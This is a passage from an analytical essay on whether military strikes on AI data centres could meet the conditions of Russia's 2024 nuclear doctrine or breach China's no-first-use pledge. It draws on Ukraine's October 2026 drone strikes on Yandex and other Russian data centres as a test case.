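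The translations differ most in 19(c). The American version has "a strike by an adversary" on vital sites, while the Russian ministry's version has "actions by an adversary affecting" critical infrastructure. The ministry's version is closer to the Russian word *vozdeystviye*, which means an effect or influence on something, or action that produces one. The word covers jamming a radio link or corrupting a computer as well as a missile strike.

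The decree uses narrower words elsewhere. It describes drones and space weapons with the Russian adjective for "strike", and its item on hazardous facilities uses another word for hitting or destroying a target. The drafters may well have chosen the broader word in 19(c) deliberately. A reader who relied on the American translation could wrongly conclude that a cyberattack can never meet 19(c).

The same translation also makes 19(c) look easier to meet by referring to sites whose disruption "would undermine" a nuclear response. The Russian noun, *sryv*, is stronger and suggests that the response breaks down or fails. The clause therefore covers many methods of attack but few targets. Ordinary commercial data centres are not among them, and those that serve nuclear forces raise separate problems.

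The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's English translation describes the threat to sovereignty as "critical" in paragraph 18 and "grave" in paragraph 19(d), but the Russian adjective is the same in both places. A reader of the translation might therefore look for two levels of danger where the Russian has one. Paragraph 18 of the translation also has Russia reserving the right to "deploy" nuclear weapons, which could mean only moving them into position, but the Russian verb means to use them.

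### Conditions that depend on the weapon

Conditions (a) and (e) are the easiest for an attack on data centres to meet, because neither depends on the intended target. Condition (a) requires reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian or allied territory. There must be more than one missile, but they need not carry nuclear warheads. Two conventional ballistic missiles fired at one data centre would meet this condition, whereas two cruise missiles that did the same damage would not.

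This does not show that Russia would answer two missiles with a nuclear weapon. When Ukraine began firing American ATACMS ballistic missiles into Russia, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, suggested that these attacks could meet the doctrine's conditions. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), argued that they only seemed to. It said that Russian thinking about responding to missile launches had for years concerned a major attack on the country's nuclear arsenal and leaders, and that Ukraine had only a limited number of fairly short-range missiles.

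Condition (e) was the main addition in 2024. It covers a massed launch of "air and space attack means", including tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, drones and hypersonic weapons, once they cross the Russian border. A nationwide strike on data centres from abroad would almost certainly meet this condition. Even if the attacker were targeting only data centres, the weapons would meet it when they crossed the border, before Russian commanders knew where most of them were going. For much of its flight, a cruise missile heading for a data centre near Moscow could look exactly like one heading for the Kremlin.

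That makes condition (e) especially dangerous in combination with launch on warning, the practice of launching nuclear weapons after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Grajewski connects the condition with Putin's long-standing fear of a strike that kills Russia's leaders. An attacker could announce in advance that it would strike only data centres, but a government planning to kill Russia's leaders would have strong reason to say the same.

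Dmitri Trenin, a prominent Russian strategist, gives (e) its broadest reading in the discussion by Krivolapov and colleagues. He considers a massed attack by missiles or drones sufficient for a nuclear strike "regardless of their capabilities". PISM would limit both this condition and the one on ballistic missiles to attacks that threaten the arsenal or the leadership. The wording supports Trenin's reading because it contains no such limit. However, Russia's conduct is more consistent with PISM's reading, since Ukraine has been attacking Russia intensively with drones and missiles for years without provoking a nuclear reply. Vadim Kozyulin, another participant in the discussion, remarked that some recent episodes could already have served as a pretext for nuclear use.

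The decree does not define "massed". Krivolapov expects Russia's leaders to decide case by case what counts and which targets would justify a nuclear response. Even a strike on three well-defended sites could qualify, since destroying them might take dozens of missiles, with decoys to distract the air defences. Clause (e) also requires the attack to cross Russia's border, so it would not cover even a large swarm of drones launched from lorries inside the country.

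### Could lost compute threaten sovereignty?

Condition (d) is the only one for which the loss of the computers themselves could matter. The decree does not define sovereignty, and other Russian documents use the word broadly. Grajewski traces how the concept has grown to include regime stability, freedom from foreign political interference, economic autonomy and control over information. Russia's 2021 national security strategy extends sovereignty to the economy and information. The strategist Andrey Kokoshin used "real sovereignty" to mean a country's ability to resist Western encroachment on its political, economic and military autonomy.

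Someone who accepts Kokoshin's definition of sovereignty can make a serious case that a nationwide strike destroying Russia's large AI sites could threaten it, even if Russia's borders stayed the same. Suppose Russia's leaders came to believe, as Hendrycks and his co-authors do, that the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. The strike would then leave Russia unable to resist whichever state built it first.

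Russian officials also talk about technological sovereignty, which the government's 2023 Concept of Technological Development defines roughly as having critical technologies, and the means to make products with them, under national control. This idea only weakly connects data centres to nuclear doctrine, because technological sovereignty in this sense depends mainly on what a country can develop and produce. A data centre full of imported chips adds computing power but little of that ability, so losing it would not take the ability away. Russia might still be without the computing power for a long time if sanctions kept it from buying replacements.

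The text of the decree gives little support for such a broad reading. It does not contain the phrase "technological sovereignty". The word "sovereignty" occurs in paragraphs 4, 18 and 19(d), each time next to "territorial integrity" and without an adjective, which suggests it has its ordinary meaning of a state's authority over its own land and people. The threat must also be critical and come from aggression with conventional weapons. As written, the clause does not cover economic sanctions, so a ban on chip exports could not meet it, however much computing power Russia lost. Russian officials may well present sanctions as a possible trigger anyway, and Grajewski believes the vagueness lets them do so.

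A strike on one to three data centres would be very unlikely to qualify as a critical threat to sovereignty. Losing them could matter a great deal to a company or an AI project without affecting the government's authority over the country. If the same buildings also handled tax collection, pensions, bank payments and police records, destroying them could leave the state unable to perform basic functions for days or weeks. That would be a much more convincing threat to sovereignty than a delayed AI model. The clause also protects Belarus, so the same test would apply to a data centre in Minsk.

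It is debatable whether a nationwide strike on data centres would meet condition (d). Hundreds of explosions across Russia, power failures and a collapse of digital services could reasonably look like a critical threat to the state's authority. But most of that threat would come from the scale of the bombing, so a similar attack on oil refineries or railways could meet the condition on much the same grounds.

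The attacker's purpose could also matter. Under MAIM, a rival bombs data centres to make the victim give up a project on its own soil. A foreign power that uses force to dictate which technologies Russia may develop at home is fairly plainly interfering with its sovereignty, even if few people die. This would not have mattered under the 2020 formula, because a state can give up an AI project and continue to exist. The 2024 formula makes the argument possible, although Russia would still have to show that the threat was critical.

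### A lower threshold, or a vaguer one

Analysts mostly agree that Russia lowered its declared threshold, but they disagree about how well the declaration predicts Russia's behaviour. PISM concluded that the change did not make nuclear use in Ukraine more likely, because Putin would still have to weigh the international reaction and the risk of an American military response. Grajewski goes further and sees the doctrine mainly as a way to manipulate adversaries. She doubts that Putin would make a nuclear decision by carefully parsing clauses.

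The Russian experts disagree about how far the doctrine lowered the nuclear threshold. In the discussion by Krivolapov and colleagues, Kozyulin finds the threshold "noticeably lowered" and the red lines clearly defined. Prokhor Tebin, a military economist, thinks Russia lowered it with restraint and kept significant ambiguity. Krivolapov suggests that the sovereignty wording probably just explains what a threat to the state's existence already meant. If he is right, the limit in condition (d) has hardly changed, and the important change in 2024 was the addition of (e).

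The 2024 decree gives some support to the view that Russia wants to be vague. Paragraph 16 includes the principle that a potential adversary should be uncertain about the scale, time and place of possible nuclear use. This is narrower than French ambiguity, because the decree lists its conditions for nuclear use. But it leaves the most important terms in that list, "critical" and "massed", undefined, and paragraph 21 allows the president to warn other governments before using nuclear weapons without requiring it. An attacker planning to hit data centres could identify the relevant clauses but could not tell from the text how many missiles would meet the conditions for nuclear use.

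The state of the wider conflict would also influence the decision. Ian Anthony of the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) examined this in an October 2026 report, *The Present and Future of Russian Nuclear Weapons*. Delaryd (2026) summarises the report in *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* ("Russian nuclear doctrine at a crossroads"). Russian planners traditionally classified wars as local, regional or large-scale. They considered Ukraine a local war and expected to win it without nuclear weapons. They saw nuclear use as possible in a regional war against NATO members and central to a large-scale war.

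Under that scheme, the same damage could have different consequences depending on who caused it. Ukraine hit Russian data centres in October 2026 and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, but an American attack on the same buildings would put Russia in a direct war with a nuclear power. Anthony thinks the categories have become blurred because Russia has failed to defeat Ukraine and increasingly describes the war as a struggle against the West as a whole. He thinks it is hard to draw firm conclusions about how Russia will act, and expects it to keep using rhetoric, exercises and published documents to create uncertainty. The decree does not use the three categories, so an attacker could not tell from it which one would apply.

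The decree does not specify whether Russia should judge attacks one at a time or together, so ten limited strikes over a year might amount to a critical threat even if no single one did. Stulberg (2026), in *Reading Russia's Nuclear Threats*, counts well over a hundred Russian nuclear threats since February 2022 and finds a conspicuous gap between them and Russia's actions, but warns against treating the threats as empty. Ukraine's attacks deep inside Russia have included strikes on bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and the accumulated damage from many small strikes on such assets might eventually persuade Moscow to risk using nuclear weapons first. This argument is weaker for data centres, which are much less important to Russia's nuclear forces than bombers.

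*Russia's Nuclear Signalling Problem* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, describes how Western governments gradually expanded military aid to Ukraine despite repeated warnings, until actions they had once thought escalatory became routine. This familiarity has made misjudgement easier, because a government that has watched Russia ignore many apparent thresholds may assume that it will ignore the next one too.

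### Podvig's argument that the doctrine restrained Russia

Podvig argues that the doctrine, which most of this debate treats as a threat to other countries, has also limited what Russia can credibly threaten. When Putin invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he warned anyone who interfered of consequences they had never seen, and three days later he raised the readiness of Russia's strategic nuclear forces. The reaction was hostile almost everywhere, including at the UN General Assembly. To show that they had no plans to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, Russian officials fell back on the published conditions, which then required a threat to the state's existence.

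Other governments could then judge Russian threats against these conditions. Some officials suggested that a strategic defeat in Ukraine might endanger the Russian state. Podvig finds this unconvincing, because Russia could have avoided defeat by withdrawing its troops. In autumn 2022 Russia annexed Ukrainian regions while its army was retreating, apparently to be able to describe their loss as an existential threat. Hardly any country recognised the annexation, and the argument failed. In early November 2022 Russia officially affirmed that its doctrine "does not admit of expansive interpretation".

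That sentence would make it awkward for Russia to call the loss of some data centres a critical threat to sovereignty. China and India, which both spoke out against nuclear use in 2022, could ask how the claim fits the published text. For a limited strike, Podvig's argument is good evidence that Russia would have trouble justifying nuclear use to the countries whose support it needs.

The Ukraine case is less reassuring about a nationwide strike, because Russia could have ended the danger there by withdrawing, and a country under massed bombardment on its own territory does not have that option. Russia also went on to revise the doctrine in 2024. Podvig takes the revision as a sign that Russia's leaders understood how weak their argument about an existential threat was, though he is unsure whether the new wording makes it any stronger. He also acknowledges that outsiders do not know for certain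 whether Russia was considering nuclear use in 2022, so there may have been no plan for the doctrine to restrain.

### Medvedev's article of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, four days after Putin joined Trump and Xi in the Shenzhen declaration, Dmitry Medvedev published an article on sovereignty and nuclear weapons in the *Moscow Journal of International Law*. Medvedev is a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that he argues a massed conventional attack could justify a pre-emptive nuclear strike if the attack threatened Russia's existence or could cause the country unacceptable damage (*Medvedev Named a Condition for Russia's Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). He writes that the president is "not only entitled but obliged" to use nuclear weapons when the circumstances in the doctrine arise.

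Medvedev added the obligation. The decree only reserves Russia's right to use nuclear weapons under certain conditions, and it leaves the decision to the president. Medvedev's test for a conventional attack also differs from the decree's, at least as Kommersant reports it. He returns to the threat to the state's existence, wording that Russia dropped in 2024, and adds unacceptable damage. The decree uses that phrase only once, in paragraph 13, to describe what Russian nuclear weapons must be able to do to an enemy. Unacceptable damage could be a lower bar than a critical threat to sovereignty, since a government might find the loss of its largest data centres unacceptable without thinking that its authority was in danger.

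Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, reports in *Medvedev Justified Possible Nuclear Use by International Law* (2026) that Medvedev relies on a 1996 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice. The court could not decide whether nuclear use would be lawful or unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. Vesti presents this as international law not forbidding such use, but the judges left the question open, and only for a state fighting for survival. The opinion therefore offers little help to a government whose sovereignty is under threat but whose existence is not.

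Medvedev's article drew alarming headlines. Sanders (2026), *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*, a Newsweek report based on the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes his claim that Ukraine and NATO have "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility" of a nuclear strike. But Medvedev also writes that Russia has never decided to use nuclear weapons in this war because it has not needed to, and that it weighs all the factors and whether the response would be proportionate to the damage done. According to Pronedra, Putin also said in an interview published in May 2025 that there had been no need to use them.

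Medvedev's claim, taken at face value, supports the distinction between what a doctrine permits and what a state will probably do. He says the conditions for nuclear use have been met more than once, yet Russia has not used nuclear weapons. His test of proportion would also count against a nuclear reply to a limited strike, because such a strike would do far less damage than the war has already done to Russia.

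There is good reason not to take the article entirely at face value. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, interprets it as pressure on Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile attacks on Russia, according to *The Kremlin Uses Nuclear Rhetoric* (2026) on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net. The institute notes that the Kremlin regularly uses Medvedev to deliver nuclear threats. Putin himself took a different tone on 1 October, calling it essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment* (2026).

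A foreign government trying to predict how Russia would react to an attack on its data centres would have to choose between these signals. Medvedev's position on the Security Council gives him some standing, because under paragraph 24 the Council sets the main directions of nuclear deterrence policy. But under paragraph 20 only Putin's judgement of what is "critical" would count, and he has not said publicly how he would apply the word to a data centre.

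## Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026

Between 8 and 18 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit five Russian data centres. Three belonged to Yandex, which runs search, taxi, payment and cloud services and trains its own AI models. The attacks are the closest real case so far to a limited strike on a nuclear power's own soil. Putin had to respond to the loss of several data centres, though he has not said what would make such a loss "critical".

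### Russia's earlier strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia had been hitting Ukrainian data centres for about two weeks by then. From late September it damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, according to *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza. The Russian Defence Ministry coined the phrase in the headline. The strikes disrupted internet access and television broadcasts. Ukraine limited the damage by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to the Associated Press in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), published by ABC News.

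Russia's Defence Ministry presented its targets as part of the Ukrainian war effort. On 10 October it announced further strikes on data centres, ports and ships that it said were working for Ukraine, according to *Russia's Army Hit a Data Centre in Kyiv* (2026), from the business newspaper Vedomosti. *Russian Forces Hit Five Data Centres in Ukraine in October* (2026), from the state broadcaster RT, put the month's total at five data centres.

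Ukraine offered its own justification, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the legal questions that both sides' attacks raise. Russia's position also matters for its nuclear doctrine, because a government that treats data centres abroad as ordinary military targets will struggle to persuade China or India that an attack on one at home is an extraordinary act of aggression.

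President Volodymyr Zelensky described the first attack on Yandex as a reply in kind, telling journalists on 8 October, "We hit back." Ukraine had spent the previous months attacking oil refineries and the warehouses of Russia's biggest online retailers, and *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) treats the strikes on data centres as a new phase of that campaign against the economy. Nothing in Kyiv's explanation suggests that it was trying to stop Russia from building a dangerous AI system, the motive Hendrycks and his co-authors have in mind.

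### Five sites in eleven days

| Date | Site | Company | What was there | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | The Chervonenkis and Lyapunov supercomputers | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | The company's largest data centre | Several modules knocked out |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | The Galushkin supercomputer | Complete shutdown |
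| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | A data centre and AI hub, still under construction | Not disclosed |
| 18 October | St Petersburg | VKontakte | Servers for Russia's equivalent of Facebook | Not disclosed |

Nobody was hurt at Sasovo. Yandex had rehearsed for an accident that disabled one of its six data centres, but it lost the full use of three within four days. It is unclear why the air defences near the sites failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too few defences to cover so much territory.

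Each of the five attacks on its own fits the definition of a limited strike. Together they go slightly beyond it but fall far short of a nationwide strike.

### What stopped working

Many of the outages affected services unrelated to AI. Some Yandex Pay customers reported that they could not access their money, and one said they had none left for food. The failures also affected media websites, St Petersburg's Pulkovo airport and a service that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood glucose, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026). In Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, people could not order taxis or food through Yandex. Russian arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings.

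Russia's own "digital sovereignty" policy made this worse by requiring companies to store their data inside the country, so they could not keep copies abroad as Ukraine had done. A Russian lawyer could use this to argue that a strike on domestic data centres does unusual harm to sovereignty because the state cannot fall back on data stored abroad, but the government chose the policy and could relax it.

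### The setback to Russian AI

All three Yandex supercomputers went out of service. One of them, Chervonenkis, was the most powerful that Russia had publicly disclosed, and it ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The science publication T-invariant asked four computing specialists about the damage, and all were convinced that it was serious (republished by Meduza as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development*, 2026).

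They reason that a fire could ruin a supercomputer without the flames reaching it. Yandex cools many of its servers with outside air, which fans draw in through filters and blow past the racks. In a fire, the same fans can pull in soot. Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, and the tracks on a circuit board are so close together that a few particles can bridge them and cause a short circuit. Smoke can also corrode the metal over time. Liquid cooling would have given better protection, but Yandex had begun to introduce it only that summer.

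The specialists thought it could take months to clean the equipment and years to replace the damaged Nvidia chips. They inferred this from how such buildings work, since Yandex has said little about the state of the machines. The estimates are still plausible, because the supercomputers run on Nvidia A100s, American-designed chips that sanctions make hard to replace.

Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, a Russian activist group, said the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects a minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Both can be right, because a country can lose a large share of its own AI hardware without affecting the countries in the lead.

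### The official response

The first task was to restore services. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, said his ministry had found extra sites where Yandex could move its key systems, according to The Moscow Times' *Government Says It Helped Yandex Migrate Systems After Data Center Attacks* (2026). On 2 November, Putin signed a decree requiring private data centre owners to reserve 10% of their capacity to keep the country's IT infrastructure working, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026).

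Shadayev also called the attack on Yandex unprecedented and told a parliamentary committee that his ministry and the Defence Ministry were working out how to protect the sites, according to the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta in *Ministries Seek Ways to Protect Russian Data Centres* (2026). Oleg Matveychev, a member of parliament, wanted to put data centres underground in Siberia, the news site Lenta.ru reported in *Russia Urged to Build Doomsday Data Centres in the Depths of Siberia* (2026).

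Russia retaliated with the weapons it was already using. On 10 October it hit the internet provider Tenet's data centre in Odesa and a facility of the bank UkrSibbank in Kyiv. According to Lenta.ru's *Russia Comments on Response to Strike on Yandex Data Centre* (2026), Senator Dmitry Perminov said that Russia regularly answers attacks like the one on Sasovo. In the newspaper Izvestia's *Expert Names Russian Targets After Strikes on Yandex* (2026), the military commentator Yuri Knutov expected strikes on Ukrainian energy sites and on computing centres with military uses.

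Putin said nothing in public about the strikes for a week. On 14 October he held a meeting on cybersecurity and did not mention them in the part that reporters could hear. The next day, the founder of the online retailer Wildberries raised Ukraine's attacks on its warehouses at a business congress. Putin replied that Ukraine had made the first move and "shouldn't have started it", that Russia had begun to respond, and that the Ukrainians were now "squealing" about energy facilities and other sites, "including data centers".

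Journalists disagreed about what Putin meant. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) describes the remarks as a promise to retaliate for the strikes on Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) says it is unclear whether he meant Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres or Russia's on Ukrainian ones. Meduza's caution seems right, because the people Putin described as "squealing" are Ukrainians complaining about Russian attacks. His claim about who started it also fits the warehouses better than the data centres, since his Defence Ministry had announced its "digital detox" before any drone reached Sasovo. Under either reading, the retaliation he described was conventional and already under way.

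### No official invoked the nuclear doctrine

No Russian official appears to have publicly connected the data-centre strikes with the nuclear doctrine. Putin came closest to the doctrine's wording at the cybersecurity meeting, where he spoke of "direct and hybrid aggression from abroad". The doctrine also uses the word "aggression", but Putin was describing the background to growing cyber threats and asked only for proposals to improve digital security.

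This silence is informative because Russian leaders were talking about nuclear weapons at the time. On 10 September the broadcaster Moscow 24 reported Medvedev as saying that Russia had the right to use them, in *Medvedev: Russia Could Strike Ukraine So That No Stone Is Left Standing* (2026). The Greek broadcaster Skai reported in *Putin: If Kaliningrad Is Threatened* (2026) that on 1 October, a week before Sasovo, Putin said Moscow would consider using every weapon in its arsenal if anyone threatened Kaliningrad, Russia's territory between Poland and Lithuania. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) argues that Putin does not want a nuclear war but raises the threat to coerce. If so, the attacks on Yandex were an obvious occasion to raise it again, but he did not.

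Other explanations for the silence are less reassuring. Russian officials wanted the damage to look manageable. Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information technology, called for restraint in judging the attacks and said that some questions about them should not be discussed in public, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Duma Urges Restraint in Assessing Attacks on Yandex Data Centres* (2026). To call the attacks a critical threat, Putin would have had to admit that a few nights of drone raids had endangered Russia's sovereignty.

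Nuclear threats may also have become less useful. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* (Desyatnikov, 2026) argues that by late October 2025 they had failed to intimidate Trump and had lost much of their influence on Western policy. A leader who expects a threat to fail may not make it, even if he takes the harm seriously. Public silence also doesn't rule out a private warning to Washington or Kyiv.

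### How the strikes compare with the declared conditions

Most of the conditions in paragraph 19 are easy to rule out. Ukraine used drones, so the condition on ballistic missiles did not apply, and neither did the one on weapons of mass destruction. Nothing in the reporting suggests that Russia's nuclear forces depended on the Yandex, Sberbank or VKontakte sites, as condition (c) would require.

Russia has a slightly stronger case under condition (d), on critical threats to sovereignty, because the outages reached banking and the courts, which are closer to the functions of a state than chatbots are. But it is hard to see how any threat to sovereignty was critical, since the courts postponed hearings but stayed open, and the government kept collecting proposals and issuing decrees.

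Condition (e), on massed launches across the border, depends on the size of the whole raid. Ukraine had been attacking refineries with waves of drones for months. On Trenin's broad reading, some of those earlier raids would probably have met the condition already, and the attack on Sasovo added nothing new. On PISM's narrower reading, which requires a danger to the nuclear arsenal or the leadership, none of the five strikes came close to meeting the condition.

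The strikes also suggest that an attacker facing weak air defences could disable important AI hardware with a raid far too small to reasonably be called "massed". A data centre is a large building full of delicate equipment, and the Associated Press notes that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. Better defences would make an attack less likely to succeed, but they might also make an attempt look more like the start of a major war, because the attacker would have to send more drones.

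Paragraph 11, which covers attackers supported by a nuclear state, is much easier to apply. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, but nuclear powers have armed and financed it throughout the war. Even Jared Kushner, an American envoy, has described the fighting as an indirect conflict in which the European Union funds and arms Kyiv against Russia. The EU includes France, which has nuclear weapons. Russia could therefore have called the attack on Sasovo a joint attack by Ukraine and its nuclear-armed backers with only a slightly loose reading of the text.

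Moscow had good reasons not to blame Washington. Even if it had, it would still have needed to meet one of the conditions for nuclear use. The accusation would also have been awkward that month, because Trump was complaining that Ukraine's attacks on refineries raised world oil prices, and he had just agreed with Putin to import Russian diesel. On 15 October Putin did mention Ukraine's "sponsors", but he described them as governments that Kyiv asks to restrain Russia, not as participants in the attack.

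### Kursk and the bomber bases

Two earlier Ukrainian attacks came closer to meeting the doctrine's conditions than the strikes on Yandex did. One was the incursion into Kursk region, where Ukrainian troops held territory from August 2024 until the following spring. Putin approved the new doctrine by decree in November 2024, and it named territorial integrity as something Russia might defend with nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops continued to occupy Russian land for several months after that.

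Russia used conventional forces, with help from North Korean troops, to drive the Ukrainians out. GZERO Media's *Putin loosens the muzzle on Russia's nuclear weapons* notes that Putin signed the decree within hours of Ukraine's first attack on Russia with American long-range missiles. Even then, his nuclear forces do not seem to have moved. Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, said he saw no change in their posture, according to the Washington Examiner's *Putin’s nuclear brinkmanship and Potemkin’s village*.

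On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several air bases with drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The drones damaged or destroyed long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. Unlike the data centres, these targets were part of Russia's nuclear forces, which made condition (c) relevant. Russia could argue that the attack caused disruption, but it could still retaliate with its submarines and land-based missiles. It responded by attacking Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones.

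Russia had responded conventionally to the Kursk incursion and the bomber attack. Unlike those attacks, the October strikes took no land and destroyed no nuclear-capable aircraft, so a conventional response was to be expected. The outcome therefore adds only modestly to the evidence that Russia tolerates such attacks.

The most dangerous moment of the war seems to have come in September and October 2022, when Russia's army risked a disaster at Kherson. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) graded Russia's nuclear threats and rated one, from those months, as urgent, according to the newsletter NSD in *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*. This suggests that the prospect of a large military defeat worried Moscow more than the destruction of valuable things inside Russia.

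### Putin on why he has not used nuclear weapons

Putin gave a reason for not using nuclear weapons in Ukraine when he said in his May 2025 interview that Russia had enough strength and means to finish the war as it wished. He also said he hoped Russia would not need them. He was speaking shortly after Russia announced it had retaken Kursk, and a few weeks before the attack on the bombers.

In this explanation, nuclear use depends on whether Russia can get what it wants without nuclear weapons, rather than on whether an attack meets a clause in the decree. This suggests that a strike on data centres would be more dangerous if Russia had no good conventional reply. In October 2026 it had many, including further strikes on Ukrainian data centres, which it had already been bombing. Pandey's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Could Use Tactical Nuclear Weapons In Ukraine* cites reports from that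 summer that are consistent with this explanation. They described nuclear use as a last resort and said that Moscow was considering heavier conventional strikes instead.

On 1 October 2026 Putin sounded more worried about losing control. He told the Valdai forum, an annual gathering of Russia specialists, that ever harsher retaliation leads to a "fatal point of no return", Reuters reported for The Moscow Times. *Putin Urged Avoiding the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the state agency RIA Novosti, reports that he also said a gun hanging on the wall will eventually go off, and that the world should keep this in mind and avoid it. He gave the warning about Kaliningrad on the same day, so he was willing to name a territory that he might defend with any weapon. Within three weeks he had a chance to say something similar about data centres, and he did not take it.

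In late November, Kushner said that Putin had agreed not to use nuclear weapons and had assured the Americans that he had no intention of doing so. *Putin Agreed Not to Use Nuclear Weapons* (2026), from the Ukrainian site ForUA, quotes Kushner and reports no limits on the promise, but the headline of *Putin Pledged to the US Not to Use Nuclear Weapons in Ukraine* (2026), from the Greek site OnAlert, limits it to Ukraine. Kushner's statement is a second-hand account of a private assurance, and he added that a small miscalculation could cause a major escalation. Even if the assurance is genuine, a promise about Ukraine would not cover an American or Chinese attack on the same data centres.

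### How far the case applies to a strike between AI powers

The proposals for striking data centres concern a rival close to a decisive lead in AI, and Russia was far from one. The loss of Chervonenkis did not deprive Putin of a chance at superintelligence or put a rival on the verge of it. A government that believed its survival depended on a particular training run might react very differently to losing it. The October strikes cannot show how such a government would react, because nobody in Moscow had reason to believe this about Yandex.

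Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so when drones approached Sasovo, Russian commanders did not have to ask whether this was the start of an attack on their missile silos by a country able to destroy them. They would have to ask this during an American raid. But the United States could also answer a Russian nuclear strike with its own, so Russia would have more reason for restraint as well as more reason for alarm. The Ukrainian case does not show which would be stronger.

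By October 2026 Russia and Ukraine had also been fighting for more than four and a half years, and each was used to having its refineries, power stations and warehouses bombed. A drone strike on a data centre was one more attack of a familiar kind. In peacetime the same strike would be the first act of a war, and the victim would have to interpret it without years of experience of how the attacker behaves.

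Finally, Russia still had working data centres. Yandex had three that the drones had not hit, and with the ministry's help it could move some systems onto other companies' servers. A nationwide strike might leave little spare capacity for such moves. A rule requiring private owners to reserve a tenth of their capacity would not help if most of their data centres had burned down.

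## China's no-first-use pledge and its reported exceptions

China's government promises never to use nuclear weapons first and states no exceptions. Russia's decree, by contrast, lists conditions for nuclear use, and readers have to interpret terms in it such as "critical" and "massed". The argument over China's pledge is about whether its leaders would keep it under heavy conventional attack, and whether they have already settled on unpublished exceptions.

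### The pledge from 1964 to 2025

China first made the pledge on 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test. It declared that it would never at any time or under any circumstances be the first to use nuclear weapons, and that it had built them to resist American nuclear blackmail. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, traces the decision to build them partly to the Korean War. Harry Truman had spoken of using nuclear weapons against Chinese troops, and Dwight Eisenhower's administration later threatened to use them to end the war.

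The wording has barely changed since. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, says China has "always remained committed to the principle of no-first-use of nuclear weapons", again at any time and under any circumstances. The government also repeats its unconditional assurance to states without nuclear weapons, and asks the other four recognised nuclear powers to join a treaty on mutual no first use, which it first proposed in 1994. A Defence Ministry spokesman repeated the pledge in June 2026, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

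According to the white paper, China is also improving its nuclear forces' "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". Early warning uses satellites and radars to detect incoming missiles, and missile penetration is the ability to get past an enemy's missile defences. The government says these improvements keep its weapons effective and deter nuclear attack. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, notes that the white paper still calls the force "lean and effective", a traditional phrase that suggests the policy has not changed even though the arsenal has grown.

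The white paper has a section on AI, next to those on space and cyberspace. In it, the government says that people should keep control of all weapons systems and that China will not enter an AI arms race, and it objects to barriers that keep countries from using technology for peaceful purposes. It does not connect any of this with its conditions for nuclear use. It comes closest to a warning about compute when it promises to take "all necessary measures" against cyberattacks on China's critical infrastructure. The same document rules out first use of nuclear weapons in any circumstances, so the phrase should not be read as a hint at nuclear weapons, though it might be elsewhere.

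On its face, the pledge rules out a nuclear reply whether the attacker destroys one server hall or every large AI site in the country, regardless of the death toll or the attacker's motive. Unlike Russia's decree, it leaves no room to argue that a nationwide strike could justify nuclear use.

The promise to non-nuclear states goes further and would, on paper, protect bases in Japan or South Korea even if American aircraft flew the raid from them. In *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation*, a commentary on China's 2008 white paper, Kristensen, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), doubts that this promise is credible. He also finds it hard to believe that China would leave its nuclear weapons unused while an invader threatened the survival of the state.

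### The white paper that left the pledge out

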